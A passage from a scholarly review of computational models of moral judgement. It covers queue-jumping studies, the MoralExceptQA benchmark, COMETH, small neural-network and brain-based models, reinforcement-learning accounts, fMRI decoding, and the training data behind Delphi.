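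The model allows weights to differ between people but not between situations. Being young adds 0.9 to Anna's utility whatever else is true of the case. The holism of reasons is the view that a feature may count for an action in one case and against it in another. On this view, no fixed weight can be right. Kim and colleagues chose addition for convenience, and they suggest trying the model on dilemmas outside traffic. Researchers have also estimated people's preferences for allocating donated kidneys, a choice hospitals actually have to make.

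### When people may jump a queue

Exceptions to everyday rules are a better test of whether a model can respond to context. Awad and colleagues deliberately studied queue-jumping rather than rare, high-stakes cases. They wrote 25 short scenarios set at a deli, an airport security check and a bathroom, each with a different reason for going to the front. At the deli, for instance, one customer needs to replace a dropped spoon, while another wants to buy a soda.

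The researchers kept the answers of 301 participants, each of whom read the scenarios for one of the three places. Participants said whether the person may go to the front. They also rated how much better or worse off this would make the queue-jumper, the people at the front, middle and back of the queue, and everyone in it combined, and they rated the outcome if everyone in the same situation did it.

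The share of participants who approved of skipping the queue varied gradually from one scenario to the next. A simple rule that people may skip a queue unless they want the thing it is for would not produce this pattern. It allows skipping for the dropped spoon but not for the soda, and it predicts almost unanimous approval or rejection in every scenario. The queue's purpose therefore mattered but could not account for the verdicts alone.

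Of all the ratings, the answer to "what if everyone did this?" correlated most strongly with the verdicts. This question is the core of universalization, and a hypothetical example shows why it might matter. Suppose that providing a new spoon or a can of soda takes the cashier twenty seconds, and that in an hour two customers drop a spoon and thirty want only a drink. If everyone who dropped a spoon went to the front, they would delay the queue by 40 seconds in total. If everyone who wanted only a drink did so, they would delay it by ten minutes. A model that considers only the delay from a single act would give the two kinds of customer the same verdict, while universalization distinguishes between them.

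A weakness of universalization is that it does not determine what counts as "the same situation". Few people have dropped a spoon, but nearly everyone wants something small from the cashier. Someone has to pick out the relevant facts before asking what would happen if everyone in the same situation did the same.

Awad and colleagues represent their findings as a three-layer network, which extends an existing notation for conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine to white if there is meat. The first layer describes the scenario, including the place and the reason for jumping the queue. The second contains the ratings of costs and benefits and the answer to the question about everyone jumping the queue. The third is the verdict. Arrows show the dependencies, and two routes lead to the verdict. People who think slowly estimate the consequences in the middle layer first, while people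 who think fast go straight from the scenario to the verdict, for example because they believe that nobody may jump a queue at airport security.

The researchers drew the direct arrow because verdicts at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom. However, the reasons for jumping the queue also differed, so the place itself may not explain the difference. The evidence about the burden on others is clearer. Most of the ratings in the middle layer had some effect on the verdict, but the rating of the queue-jumper's benefit did not. Participants seemed to consider how much the act would burden other people and to care little about how much the queue-jumper would gain.

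It is hard to say how well the network fits, because the study reports correlations and tests of whether one variable depends on another, not predictions for held-out scenarios. The researchers themselves coded whether each person wanted the queue's main service, and they admit that this is open to interpretation, since a deli queue could also be for anything the cashier does. Participants supplied the ratings in the middle layer, but a machine using the network would have to estimate how much worse off a delay would make the person at the back.

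### MoralExceptQA

A language model might be able to make these estimates from the text of a case. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test of this ability, MoralExceptQA, with 148 vignettes about possible exceptions to three rules. Of these, 66 are about jumping queues and 54 are about a man called Hank, whom a stranger asks to damage his neighbour's property in return for money or under threat. The other 28 are about a rule invented for the study, which forbids children at a summer camp to "cannonball" into the pool (jump in curled up like a ball). The rule protects the children's art from splashes in some vignettes and the art class from noise in others, so the same jump can be harmless in one version and harmful in the other.

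The table shows how many participants approved of the exception in six of the cases.

| Case | Approve |
|---|---|
| A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skips the queue | 5% |
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar orders without waiting | 88% |
| Hank breaks all his neighbour's windows for $100 | 3% |
| Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter because the stranger will otherwise kill his son | 87% |
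| A girl cannonballs quietly but with a big splash, when the rule protects the art | 32% |
| A child cannonballs to escape a bee, when the rule protects the class from noise | 70% |

A model passes an item if it correctly predicts whether most participants approved. Jin and colleagues tested several language models, including an extended version of Delphi. They also tried a method based on the psychology of rules, using OpenAI's InstructGPT. They first had InstructGPT answer questions about the rule's purpose, whether the act would defeat it, and who would gain or lose, and then asked for a verdict that took the answers into account.

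The main measure was the F1 score, which, unlike accuracy, falls sharply when a model neglects one of the two answers.

| | Accuracy | F1, all cases | F1, queues | F1, property | F1, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.8 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Always "no" | 60.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| Extended Delphi | 62.2 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 70.6 | 40.8 |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 64.4 | 53.9 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
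| InstructGPT, with the questions | 66.1 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

The questions raised InstructGPT's F1 by more than ten points but its accuracy by less than two. When asked directly, the model almost never allowed an exception, so nearly all its errors were refusals, compared with about two thirds when the questions were used. These figures imply that the questions led it to correctly allow roughly 18 more exceptions, but also to allow about 16 more that most people would have refused. It became less rigid, but not much better at telling good exceptions from bad ones.

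Nearly all the improvement came from the queue cases. On the property cases, InstructGPT did no better than a program that always answers "no", and on the invented pool rule it was only a few points above random guessing. The pool rule is the most interesting of the three for contingent situations, because no model could have learned its exceptions from training data.

Jin and colleagues also checked InstructGPT's answers to the preliminary questions. Its estimates of how much harm an act would do were better than chance, but its F1 score on the purpose of the rule was below that of random guessing. When they prompted it directly for a verdict and an explanation, 79% of its responses cited the literal rule without mentioning the new circumstances. In some cases its verdict was that cannonballs were not allowed even on a day with no art class.

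InstructGPT is several generations old, and its failures in 2022 do not show how current language models would handle the same cases.

### Contexts learned from verdicts

In the studies of rules, researchers decided in advance which aspects of a situation might justify an exception. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, instead try to infer the relevant contexts from people's verdicts. Their system, COMETH, covers six kinds of act: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and joining an illegal protest. The researchers wrote 50 short scenarios for each, partly with GPT-4. Each of 101 people answered "blame", "support" or "neutral" for 50 of the 300 scenarios, so each scenario received about 17 answers.

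COMETH first uses a language model to identify the act in each scenario, so that it compares thefts only with other thefts. It then sorts the scenarios for each act into contexts according to how people judged them. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. Of the participants who read it, 18% blamed the farmer, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. COMETH compares these shares with the average shares in each existing context using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The scenario joins the closest context if the divergence is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new one. COMETH also merges contexts that become very similar.

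The farmer's scenario ended up in a context with average shares of 8% blame, 33% neutral and 59% support, and it diverges from these averages by about 0.06. If the farmer's shares of blame and support had been swapped, the divergence would have been about 0.87, and the scenario would have needed a different context.

At this point a context is only a set of scenarios that people judged in similar proportions. To predict verdicts on new scenarios, COMETH uses a language model to identify what the scenarios in each context have in common. The language model generates five short descriptive features for each context, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night", and marks every scenario as having or lacking each feature. COMETH then fits weights that connect the features to the contexts. For a new scenario, it calculates a score for each context and predicts the most common verdict in the highest-scoring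 one. The farmer's scenario scored 1.02 for its own context and 0.74 for the next best, which corresponds to probabilities of about 38% and 28%.

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH's verdicts matched the majority's in about 60% of scenarios, against about 30% when they asked the same three language models for verdicts directly. Their detailed results suggest that part of this gain is due to answers in the wrong format. The two smaller models often failed to answer with one of the three permitted words. One of them, Llama, has a score of 100% on euthanasia with a prompt to which it never gave a usable answer, so the table of scores appears to count unusable answers as matches. Subtracting those answers gives the reported average of about 30% for direct prompting.

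The largest of the three models, Qwen, always answered in the right format, so its results give a cleaner comparison. The ranges in the table come from different prompts.

| Act | Qwen, asked directly | Qwen with COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% |
| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% |
| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% |
| Lying to support someone | 56–60% | 30–40% |
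| Lying out of self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% |
| Average | 44–46% | 57–63% |

COMETH improved the average by about 15 points, but it did worse than direct prompting on three of the six acts, including both kinds of lie. Tom's lie about the surprise party is probably closest to lying to support someone, which COMETH misjudged more than half the time.

The comparison also favours COMETH because it learned from the participants' verdicts on other scenarios, whereas Qwen had to predict their verdicts without that information. Morlat and colleagues held back two scenarios at a time when they fitted the weights, but the language model appears to have based its proposed features on all the scenarios, including those held back. Some features, such as "laptops to sell" and "snacks from cafeteria", look more like descriptions of single scenarios than of contexts.

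The language model also has to recognise the features correctly. One scenario says only that a father steals food to feed his starving children. Morlat and colleagues give the language model's coding of this scenario as an example of sensible coding. The model correctly marked an urgent need and food for a family, but it also marked "during disaster", "from warehouses", "snacks from cafeteria" and "winter essentials", none of which the text mentions. Such errors matter because COMETH's prediction depends entirely on the marks.

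COMETH creates a new context when people have judged a case and their answers are unlike those in every existing context. If nobody has judged the case, COMETH cannot detect that it is new. The probabilities of the existing contexts must add up to 100%, so COMETH always picks one of them, even if the case has little in common with any. Morlat and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot abstain, and suggest that a later version could ask people about cases on which it is very uncertain. That would help when the probabilities are close, but an unusual case can also get a high probability for the wrong context.

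### How much flexibility the researchers supplied

These models can account for differences between people and between situations. They can predict that two people will choose differently, or that people will let a diabetic go to the front of a queue but not a traveller with hours to spare. In each case, though, researchers had already decided what could vary.

| Model | What can vary | What the researchers chose |
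|---|---|---|
| Personal weights for the Moral Machine | The weight of each feature, from person to person | The characters, the 18 features and which characters have which |
| Queue network | The verdict, with the place, the reason and the expected costs | The 25 reasons, the costs to ask about and what each queue is for |
| InstructGPT with preliminary questions | The answers about each case | The questions |
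| COMETH | The number of contexts and the weights of their features | The six acts, the scenarios, the number of features per context and the thresholds for new contexts |

COMETH comes closest to finding its own features, but it finds them only in the scenarios it has. If none of the scenarios about lying involves a person who panics in crowds, no feature will represent Ada's fear, and the weights cannot reflect it.

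Preliminary questions are more promising here, because the researchers do not need to foresee the details. They can ask who would be worse off if Tom keeps the party secret without first listing crowds as a morally relevant feature. A good answer would mention Ada's panic, but whoever answers has to remember what she said in the spring and see that it bears on the party. In the study of queues, participants answered such questions about scenarios of a sentence or two, so there was nothing to overlook. Jin and colleagues had InstructGPT answer the questions, and it could not reliably say what a rule was for even when the vignette stated the rule's purpose.

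## Models built on the brain and on small neural networks

Unlike the models described so far, which take their structure from psychology or philosophy, some models take theirs from the nervous system. These are usually called "neuro-informatic", but the term has no settled meaning. Neuroinformatics normally means the software and databases that neuroscientists use, and researchers who simulate moral judgement tend to prefer terms such as "neurocomputational". A neuro-informatic model of moral judgement is one that researchers build from artificial neural networks or fit to brain data. Taken literally, this definition includes the large networks trained on text, though these owe little to neuroscience.

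Models built on the brain and on small neural networks come from three different kinds of work. Some researchers train small networks on moral cases or situations. Others write equations for how people learn from the results of their actions, then look for brain activity that corresponds to the quantities in those equations. A third group trains a classifier to tell from a brain scan what somebody is judging.

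No part of the brain seems to be devoted solely to morality. *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions* (Plebe, 2014) takes this point from several reviews of the evidence, including one by Casebeer and Patricia Churchland (2003). The areas active during moral reasoning also serve emotion and decision-making in general. A modeller can therefore begin with existing accounts of how brains learn what to seek and what to avoid.

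### A network for killing and letting die

The philosopher Paul Churchland (1998) described training a neural network as gradually imposing a function on its inputs and outputs. Nobody has to state the function. This appealed to Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general principles. He suggested that such networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without them. In 2013 the philosopher Guarini examined a network of his own to see whether it supported Dancy's suggestion.

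Guarini's Moral Case Classifier has 57 artificial neurons, or units. Eight receive the input, 24 "hidden" units process it and one outputs the verdict. The other 24 serve as a working memory. Every case is about Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or allows the other to die. The rest of the description comes from six motives and eight consequences, such as revenge, self-defence or the suffering of many innocent people. Each phrase has its own code, and the network receives the phrases one at a time. After "Jill", it copies the state of the hidden units into the memory units, so the information is still available when it receives "kills". The network is trained to output 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it is not.

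Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. He gives detailed results for two types of case, which he based on a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself and let him die, a woman pregnant through rape may have an abortion, because in both cases somebody has forcibly made one life depend on another. Guarini used four training cases of each type to train the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden but to forbid killing for the same reason. The network then classified all 66 held-out cases of the two types according to this distinction.

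Guarini also looked at how the network represented the cases. After a complete case, the state of the hidden units is a list of 24 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 24-dimensional space. A case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible. The network had therefore picked up something like Thomson's analogy without being given any information about which cases were alike. Guarini's measure of distance takes account of how widely each group of points is spread, and he accepts that another measure might give a different result.

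Guarini tested the network on incomplete cases to find out how each feature affected its output. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" alone as impermissible. It classified the case as permissible when he replaced the verb with a meaningless code and added only that the act resulted in freedom from an imposed burden. He concluded that killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts in its favour, even when the two occur together. Freedom from a burden outweighs killing in the hidden units, but the reverse is true in the step from the hidden units to the output.

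Guarini calls a regularity of this kind a contributory standard. It fixes the direction in which a feature counts but not how much. He thinks a learner needs some such regularity, because a verdict that applied only to a case as an indivisible whole would not help with the next case. He also allows that the conditions that strengthen or weaken a feature might be too numerous to state in any rule a person could use, in which case Dancy and his opponents would both be partly right. His related paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, emphasizes this limit on the length of a usable rule.

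The result is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a neural network must support particularism because nobody wrote rules into it. It is much weaker evidence about people, because Guarini chose the target verdicts himself, and the regularities he found in the network may come from them. If he had chosen verdicts in which killing sometimes counted in favour of an act, the network might have learned that too. He also did not compare its output with other people's judgements.

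Guarini acknowledges another limit, which matters more for contingent situations. "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" have no phrase in common, but someone who has learned what autonomy is can see that both acts violate it. The network could use this concept only after more training on cases that mention it, whereas people who learn a new concept often see old cases differently at once. Guarini imagines a second system that would infer such features from a description and pass them on, but he calls his own sketch too simplistic. That system would also have to infer from Ada's remark about crowds that she would not enjoy a surprise party.

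### Learning to leave an apple alone

Plebe's model is closer to a brain, at least in its layout. It consists of six sheets of artificial neurons, each named after a brain area, and its world contains only two kinds of object. One looks like an apple and tastes good, and the other is a plus sign with no pleasant taste. Apples in the bottom right quarter of the scene belong to somebody else, and a sad and angry face appears when the model encounters one there.

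| Simulated area | What it receives | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Relay in the thalamus | The picture | Passes on contrasts between light and dark |
| Primary visual cortex | The relay's signal | Represents the shape and position of the object |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | The visual signal and the taste | Learns how rewarding the object is |
| Ventral striatum | The orbitofrontal signal and the taste | Sends a signal back that reinforces the reward |
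| Amygdala | The orbitofrontal signal and, a little later, the face | Learns which objects an angry face follows |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | The orbitofrontal and amygdala signals | Weighs the reward against the bad association |

The model learns by a version of Hebb's rule, in which the connection between two units grows stronger when both are active together. A correction keeps the total strength of a unit's connections from growing without limit. The taste and the face are part of the input and take the place of reward and punishment. The model receives no feedback after each choice on whether it was right.

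Plebe first trained the model's visual cortex on simple elongated patterns, then presented both objects in all positions, with their tastes, while the amygdala was switched off. By the end of this stage the model took the apple about 90% of the time and the plus sign less than 5% of the time. Plebe then connected the amygdala and introduced the face. After this second stage the model took fewer than 1% of the forbidden apples but still more than 90% of the free ones.

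The circuit in Plebe's model learned to tell forbidden apples from free ones, but Plebe supplied the categories and the instruction to leave forbidden apples alone, so his claim that the model "has learned a moral rule" seems to overstate the result. To read the model's decisions, he first identifies which units in the last sheet respond most distinctively to each of three situations: a free apple, a forbidden apple and a plus sign. When a new scene appears, he compares the activity of the three groups of units and takes the most active group to identify the situation. He then uses a fixed list to choose the action, which is to take a free apple and leave a forbidden apple or a plus sign alone.

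It is also doubtful that the model learned a moral lesson. The angry face affects its choice through the amygdala, whose signal counts against taking the object. A picture of a wasp fed in by the same route would presumably have taught it to avoid the same corner. Plebe follows philosophers who tie moral properties closely to emotions, and on that view learning from an angry face is at least part of learning that theft is wrong. But people distinguish between what is wrong and what is merely dangerous or unpopular, and the model has no way to do so. It would leave the apple alone even if the owner offered it.

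Plebe expects his contribution to moral science to be modest. The model covers a single situation, the temptation to steal food, and omits brain areas that are probably involved, such as the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex. He calls its world a pale resemblance of a real one, though it is richer than the worlds of earlier brain models of decision-making, including one whose only input was a number that was positive for a gain and negative for a loss. The simulation does show that a circuit with roughly these connections can learn to pass up a reward in one place and take it in another.

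### Judging acts and judging outcomes

In the second kind of work, researchers use brain data to test a model made of equations. Much of this work began as a response to Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. In 2001, Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas like the footbridge and the lever. Cases of close physical harm produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and less personal cases produced more in areas associated with deliberate reasoning. Greene concluded that people reject pushing the man because of a fast emotional reaction and accept sacrificing one for five when they reason. Christensen and Gomila, in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, describe this as a theory that sets reason against emotion. The theory also doesn't specify how a reader gets from the words of a story to a feeling of a certain strength, or how that feeling combines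 with the number of lives.

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, proposed to supply the steps from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. One way to choose an action is to look ahead. A model-based learner represents what each action would lead to, as a chess player does, and chooses the action with the best expected result. This takes a lot of computation when there are many possible consequences. A model-free learner stores a single value for each action in each kind of situation and updates it after every experience:

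new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, determines how far one experience moves the value. Suppose a small boy has no expectations about pushing other children, so the value of pushing is 0. He pushes a playmate, who cries, and his mother scolds him. Together, the crying and the scolding are worth −10 to him. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new value is 0 + 0.2 × (−10 − 0) = −2. If the same thing happens again, the value falls to −2 + 0.2 × (−10 + 2) = −3.6.

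This stored value doesn't include the reason pushing is bad. If the playmate is standing in front of a moving car, a model-free learner still assigns pushing a value of −3.6, while a model-based learner can predict that a push would save her. Crockett points out that model-based learning resembles consequentialism in evaluating an action by its outcome, while model-free learning resembles deontology in evaluating the action itself.

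She adds a third system, called Pavlovian, which produces reflex-like approach to good things and withdrawal from bad ones. In her account, each system in effect votes on the action, and the brain adds up the votes. You can stop the trolley with the large man's body by pushing him off the footbridge or by flipping a switch that opens a trapdoor under him. The outcomes are the same, but people are much less willing to approve of the push. The following votes for acting are invented. The last row applies the logistic function to their sum.

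| | Push | Trapdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based: five lives against one | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Model-free: past results of this kind of action | −1.5 | 0 |
| Pavlovian: withdrawal from an expected horror | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability of approving | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Pushing people has typically led to bad outcomes in the past and flipping switches has not, so the model-free system assigns a lower value to pushing. Physical contact may also make the expected horror more vivid.

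Crockett offers another explanation of the difference between means and side effects. When people think ahead and reach a terrible outcome, they may stop following that branch of the decision tree. Suppose saving five lives is worth 5 and one death is worth −1, for a total of 4. If the man is standing on a side track, his death is on a separate branch, so a person who cuts that branch off drops the −1 and keeps the 5, which makes flipping the switch look even better. In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch, so cutting the branch at the death also removes the 5 and leaves 0. Crockett can separate such cases using only a reluctance to think about deaths, whereas Mikhail's grammar of actions needs a rule about battery and an exception for double effect. Like Mikhail, though, she assumes that the reader has already turned the story into a tree.

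The evidence for the proposal is suggestive. Patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which may bring model-free values into moral judgements, are less likely than others to reject pushing the man. Drugs that enhance serotonin, which researchers have linked to Pavlovian reactions, make people more likely to reject such harm. But these findings were already known when Crockett proposed her account, and she chose the three systems partly because they fit them. As the invented table shows, three adjustable votes can reproduce any pair of approval rates. A serious test has to obtain the votes independently of the verdicts they are meant to explain.

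*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020) compared how people learned with their answers to a questionnaire about their moral views. In an exploratory analysis, people who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several tended to rely more on model-free learning when they had to avoid harming someone else. The correlation was 0.37 in 36 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.62, so the link could be anything from negligible to strong.

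Researchers also disagree about which system produces moral judgements. In *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, May, Workman and colleagues contrast Crockett's view with that of Fiery Cushman, who attributes them mainly to the model-free system. Cushman compares moral habits to those of American tourists who keep tipping in countries where nobody expects it. May and colleagues reply that a Pavlovian reflex would explain the refusal to push someone in front of the trolley equally well. They suggest giving people the trolley problem repeatedly. A gradual change in their views would suggest model-free learning, while the lack of one would suggest a reflex.

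### Money for oneself, shocks for someone else

*Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict* (Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2023) reports a more detailed test, with 79 participants online and 27 others in a brain scanner. In each round, participants chose between two symbols. One led to a high payment 80% of the time and, also 80% of the time, to a painful electric shock to another person's hand. The other usually led to a low payment and a painless shock. Participants saw the shocks in recorded videos of the victim's face and had to learn from experience which symbol was which.

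Of the online participants, 29 mostly chose the considerate symbol, 24 mostly chose the lucrative one, and 26 showed no clear preference. Fornari and colleagues wanted to know whether participants learned a single value for each symbol, with money and shocks already combined, or learned separate expectations for money and shocks and combined them only when they chose.

A hypothetical participant gives her own money a weight of 0.3 and the victim's pain a weight of −0.7, and she has learned the true probabilities.

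| | Lucrative symbol | Considerate symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Money: 0.3 × chance of a high payment | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Pain: −0.7 × chance of a painful shock | −0.56 | −0.14 |
| Total | −0.32 | −0.08 |

She prefers the considerate symbol. The experimenter then announces that there will be no more shocks. If she has stored the two expectations separately, she can ignore the second row, compare 0.24 with 0.06 and switch to the lucrative symbol at once. If she has stored only the totals, she will stay with the considerate symbol until new experience changes the totals.

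In the online experiment, Fornari and colleagues made such announcements after ten rounds and examined the next choice, which participants made before seeing any new outcome. Those with a clear preference changed their choices substantially when they learned that the outcome they cared about more would no longer occur. They kept choosing as before when the other outcome was withdrawn. This is strong evidence for separate expectations, and a model that tracked money and shocks separately also described the choices best. The change was smaller than in the invented example, probably because people had learned less about the outcome that mattered less to them. When participants estimated the probabilities, those who spared the victim saw the difference between the symbols more clearly for shocks than for money, and those who preferred the money showed the opposite bias.

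The model has a weight for each person, similar to those that Kim and colleagues estimated from the Moral Machine. The weight also predicted how the same people behaved in a separate task where they could make a personal sacrifice to help someone. This is better evidence for the model than a good fit to the original choices. But the experiment, like the Moral Machine, recorded choices rather than moral judgements.

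In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation* (2026), Benistant, Guigon and colleagues let participants cheat in a game after seeing others behave honestly or dishonestly. Participants cheated more after seeing dishonest behaviour, but seeing honest behaviour did not change how much they cheated. In the model that best described their behaviour, learning that others had cheated shifted the value participants placed on their options. Across the whole group, the researchers found no brain region that encoded this shift. They found a signal in the lateral prefrontal cortex only when they accounted for how much each person tended to conform. A quantity can therefore be useful in a model of behaviour even when no brain region obviously encodes it.

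### Reading a judgement from a scan

Decoding works in the other direction, from brain activity to what a person is thinking about. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue. Older studies compared the average activity of whole areas, whereas decoding uses the pattern across many cubes. Researchers train a classifier on labelled scans, with labels such as "accidental harm" and "intentional harm", then test it on scans it was not trained on.

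May and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Koster-Hale and colleagues decoded activity in the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear that helps people understand what others believe and intend. The patterns of activity predicted how individuals differed in judging accidental and intentional harms. Researchers can apply the same method to different kinds of wrong, such as harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity.

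If five kinds of wrong are equally common, a decoder that guesses at random is right 20% of the time. A decoder that reached 30% on enough scans would show that brain activity carries information about the kind of wrong, but it would still mislabel seven scans in ten. It might also be responding to other differences between the stories, since stories about harm tend to mention injuries and stories about disloyalty tend to mention families and teams.

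A reliable decoder shows that information is present in an area, but not that the brain uses it there. To test whether it does, researchers have to interfere with the area's activity. May and colleagues describe an experiment in which magnetic pulses disrupted the temporoparietal junction while people judged failed attempts to harm someone. The disruption led people to judge the attempts less harshly, as if the bad intention counted for less and the lack of injury for more. Together with the decoding result, this is good evidence that the area contributes information about intentions to moral judgement.

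However, a decoder has a basic limitation as an algorithmic model of moral judgement, because its input is the brain activity of someone who is already judging the case. It could at best identify that person's judgement, and could not be used to determine from a description of Tom's lie whether it was wrong.

### From an active circuit to an algorithm

Some of the enthusiasm for brain-based models depends on a step from "this circuit is active during moral judgement" to "an algorithm based on this circuit reproduces moral judgement". The step fails for two reasons. First, activity in a brain area is not enough to identify a mental process. May and colleagues give the example of the amygdala, which is involved in fear, motivation and reward. If it is more active when people refuse to push the man, they may be afraid, or something else may be going on. Second, knowing the mental process is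 not enough to work out the procedure. Even if the people who refuse are afraid, the scan does not show whether the fear came from years of scolding or from a reflex, or how they weighed it against five lives.

*Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually clear evidence that circuits and algorithms are loosely connected. The researchers showed people pairs of pictures in a scanner. In some blocks participants chose the picture with the more serious moral violation, and in others the picture that covered more of the background. Only the question changed, while the pictures and buttons stayed the same. The researchers also controlled how close the two pictures were. They defined conflict as 100% minus the difference between a participant's ratings, so violations rated 80% and 30% had a conflict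 of 50%, and violations rated 80% and 75% had a conflict of 95%.

The same drift-diffusion model fitted both kinds of choice. In this model, evidence for one picture or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold, and the person then answers. The closer the two pictures are, the more slowly the evidence builds up, so people take longer and make more mistakes. But moral and perceptual conflict went with different brain activity. In some areas, including the temporoparietal junction, the signal rose with one kind of conflict and fell with the other. In Marr's terms, the two tasks had a similar algorithm but different physical realisations. Anyone inferring the algorithm from the active areas would have expected two different ones.

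Defenders of brain data have a good reply, which May and colleagues take from the philosopher Edouard Machery. An observation need not identify a mental process on its own to be useful. It is enough that one theory leads us to expect it more than a rival does. Zhu and colleagues' results count against the theory that the brain represents moral and perceptual conflict on one common scale. They also make it harder to accept, without qualification, May and colleagues' own suggestion that people use the same neural mechanisms to choose a car and to blame a wrongdoer. (Choosing a car is not much like comparing the sizes of pictures, so the suggestion could still be true.)

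People who take the money might do so because they hardly register the other person's pain, or because they register it but give it little weight. Behaviour alone could not easily separate these explanations, but Fornari and colleagues' brain scans favour the second. In the network that responds to the sight of pain, prediction errors about the shocks did not depend on a person's preferences. Signals did reflect those preferences in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where the brain is thought to combine values. This evidence is not conclusive, because only 3 of the 27 people in the scanning experiment clearly preferred the money, and all 27 were women.

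Brain data can thus help researchers choose between models they have already specified, but people still have to prepare the models' inputs. Fornari and colleagues' participants learned about two symbols and two outcomes. The drift-diffusion model starts at an even later stage, with each participant's own ratings of how serious the violations are. It describes how people compare two wrongs they have already judged, so someone would have to rate a new picture before the model could be applied to it.

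## Models trained on millions of written judgements

Guarini had to give every phrase about Jack and Jill its own code before his network could process a case. A language model takes a description in ordinary words, so nobody has to list the features of a case or mark which ones are present. It learns to return verdicts through two stages of training.

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict words that are missing from a text or come next in it. It represents each word as a long list of numbers and adjusts the list to fit the surrounding words, so "killing" gets different numbers in "killing a bear" and "killing time". Each poor prediction leads to small changes in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its calculations. After training on enough text, the model gives similar numbers to expressions that people use in similar ways.

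In the second stage, researchers continue the training on descriptions paired with people's verdicts. For each pair, the training program calculates a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded verdict. If the description is "swatting a mosquito" and the model gives the recorded verdict, "it's okay", a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. At a probability of 0.9 it would be only 0.11, so the program changes the parameters in the direction that raises the probability. The model uses the same parameters for descriptions of wasps and rats, so its verdicts on those shift too. This is how the model can return a verdict on a description that was not in its training data, although nobody has specified which properties of the case matter.

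### Two early steps

The Moral Choice Machine, which Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues presented in 2019, omitted the second stage. It used a network that turns whole sentences into points in a space, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. To score an action such as killing people, it compared the question "Should I kill people?" with the answers "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". With invented closeness values of 0.50 for "yes" and 0.58 for "no", the score would be −0.08, and the minus sign would mark the action as bad. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that Schramowski and others later found such a "moral direction" in the language models BERT and GPT-3, and that it agreed well with people's ratings of short phrases. Such a score reflects how people write about an action, and people write "you should"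 for many reasons unrelated to morality.

ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, gave researchers labelled cases for the second stage. Its deliberately clear-cut scenarios cover justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT models, reports commonsense morality scores of 88.5% for BERT-large, 90.4% for RoBERTa-large and 89.3% for GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt. On justice, the same models scored 32.7%, 56.7% and 96.2%. Fairly small models could already match people's verdicts on clear-cut everyday cases, and GPT-4 was ahead only on the parts of the dataset tied to a particular kind of moral reason.

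### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021, with a website where anyone could type in a situation and get a verdict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the fullest account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They had trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets.

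| Source | Judgements | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, with notes on whether they are offensive |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios from the commonsense part |

The 1.7 million judgements were derived from a smaller number made by people. Jiang and colleagues used a program to turn each rule of thumb into its opposite ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others") and label the opposite as something to disagree with. They also combined actions with different amounts of background and rewrote statements as questions. Most of the annotators whose backgrounds are on record were educated white Americans.

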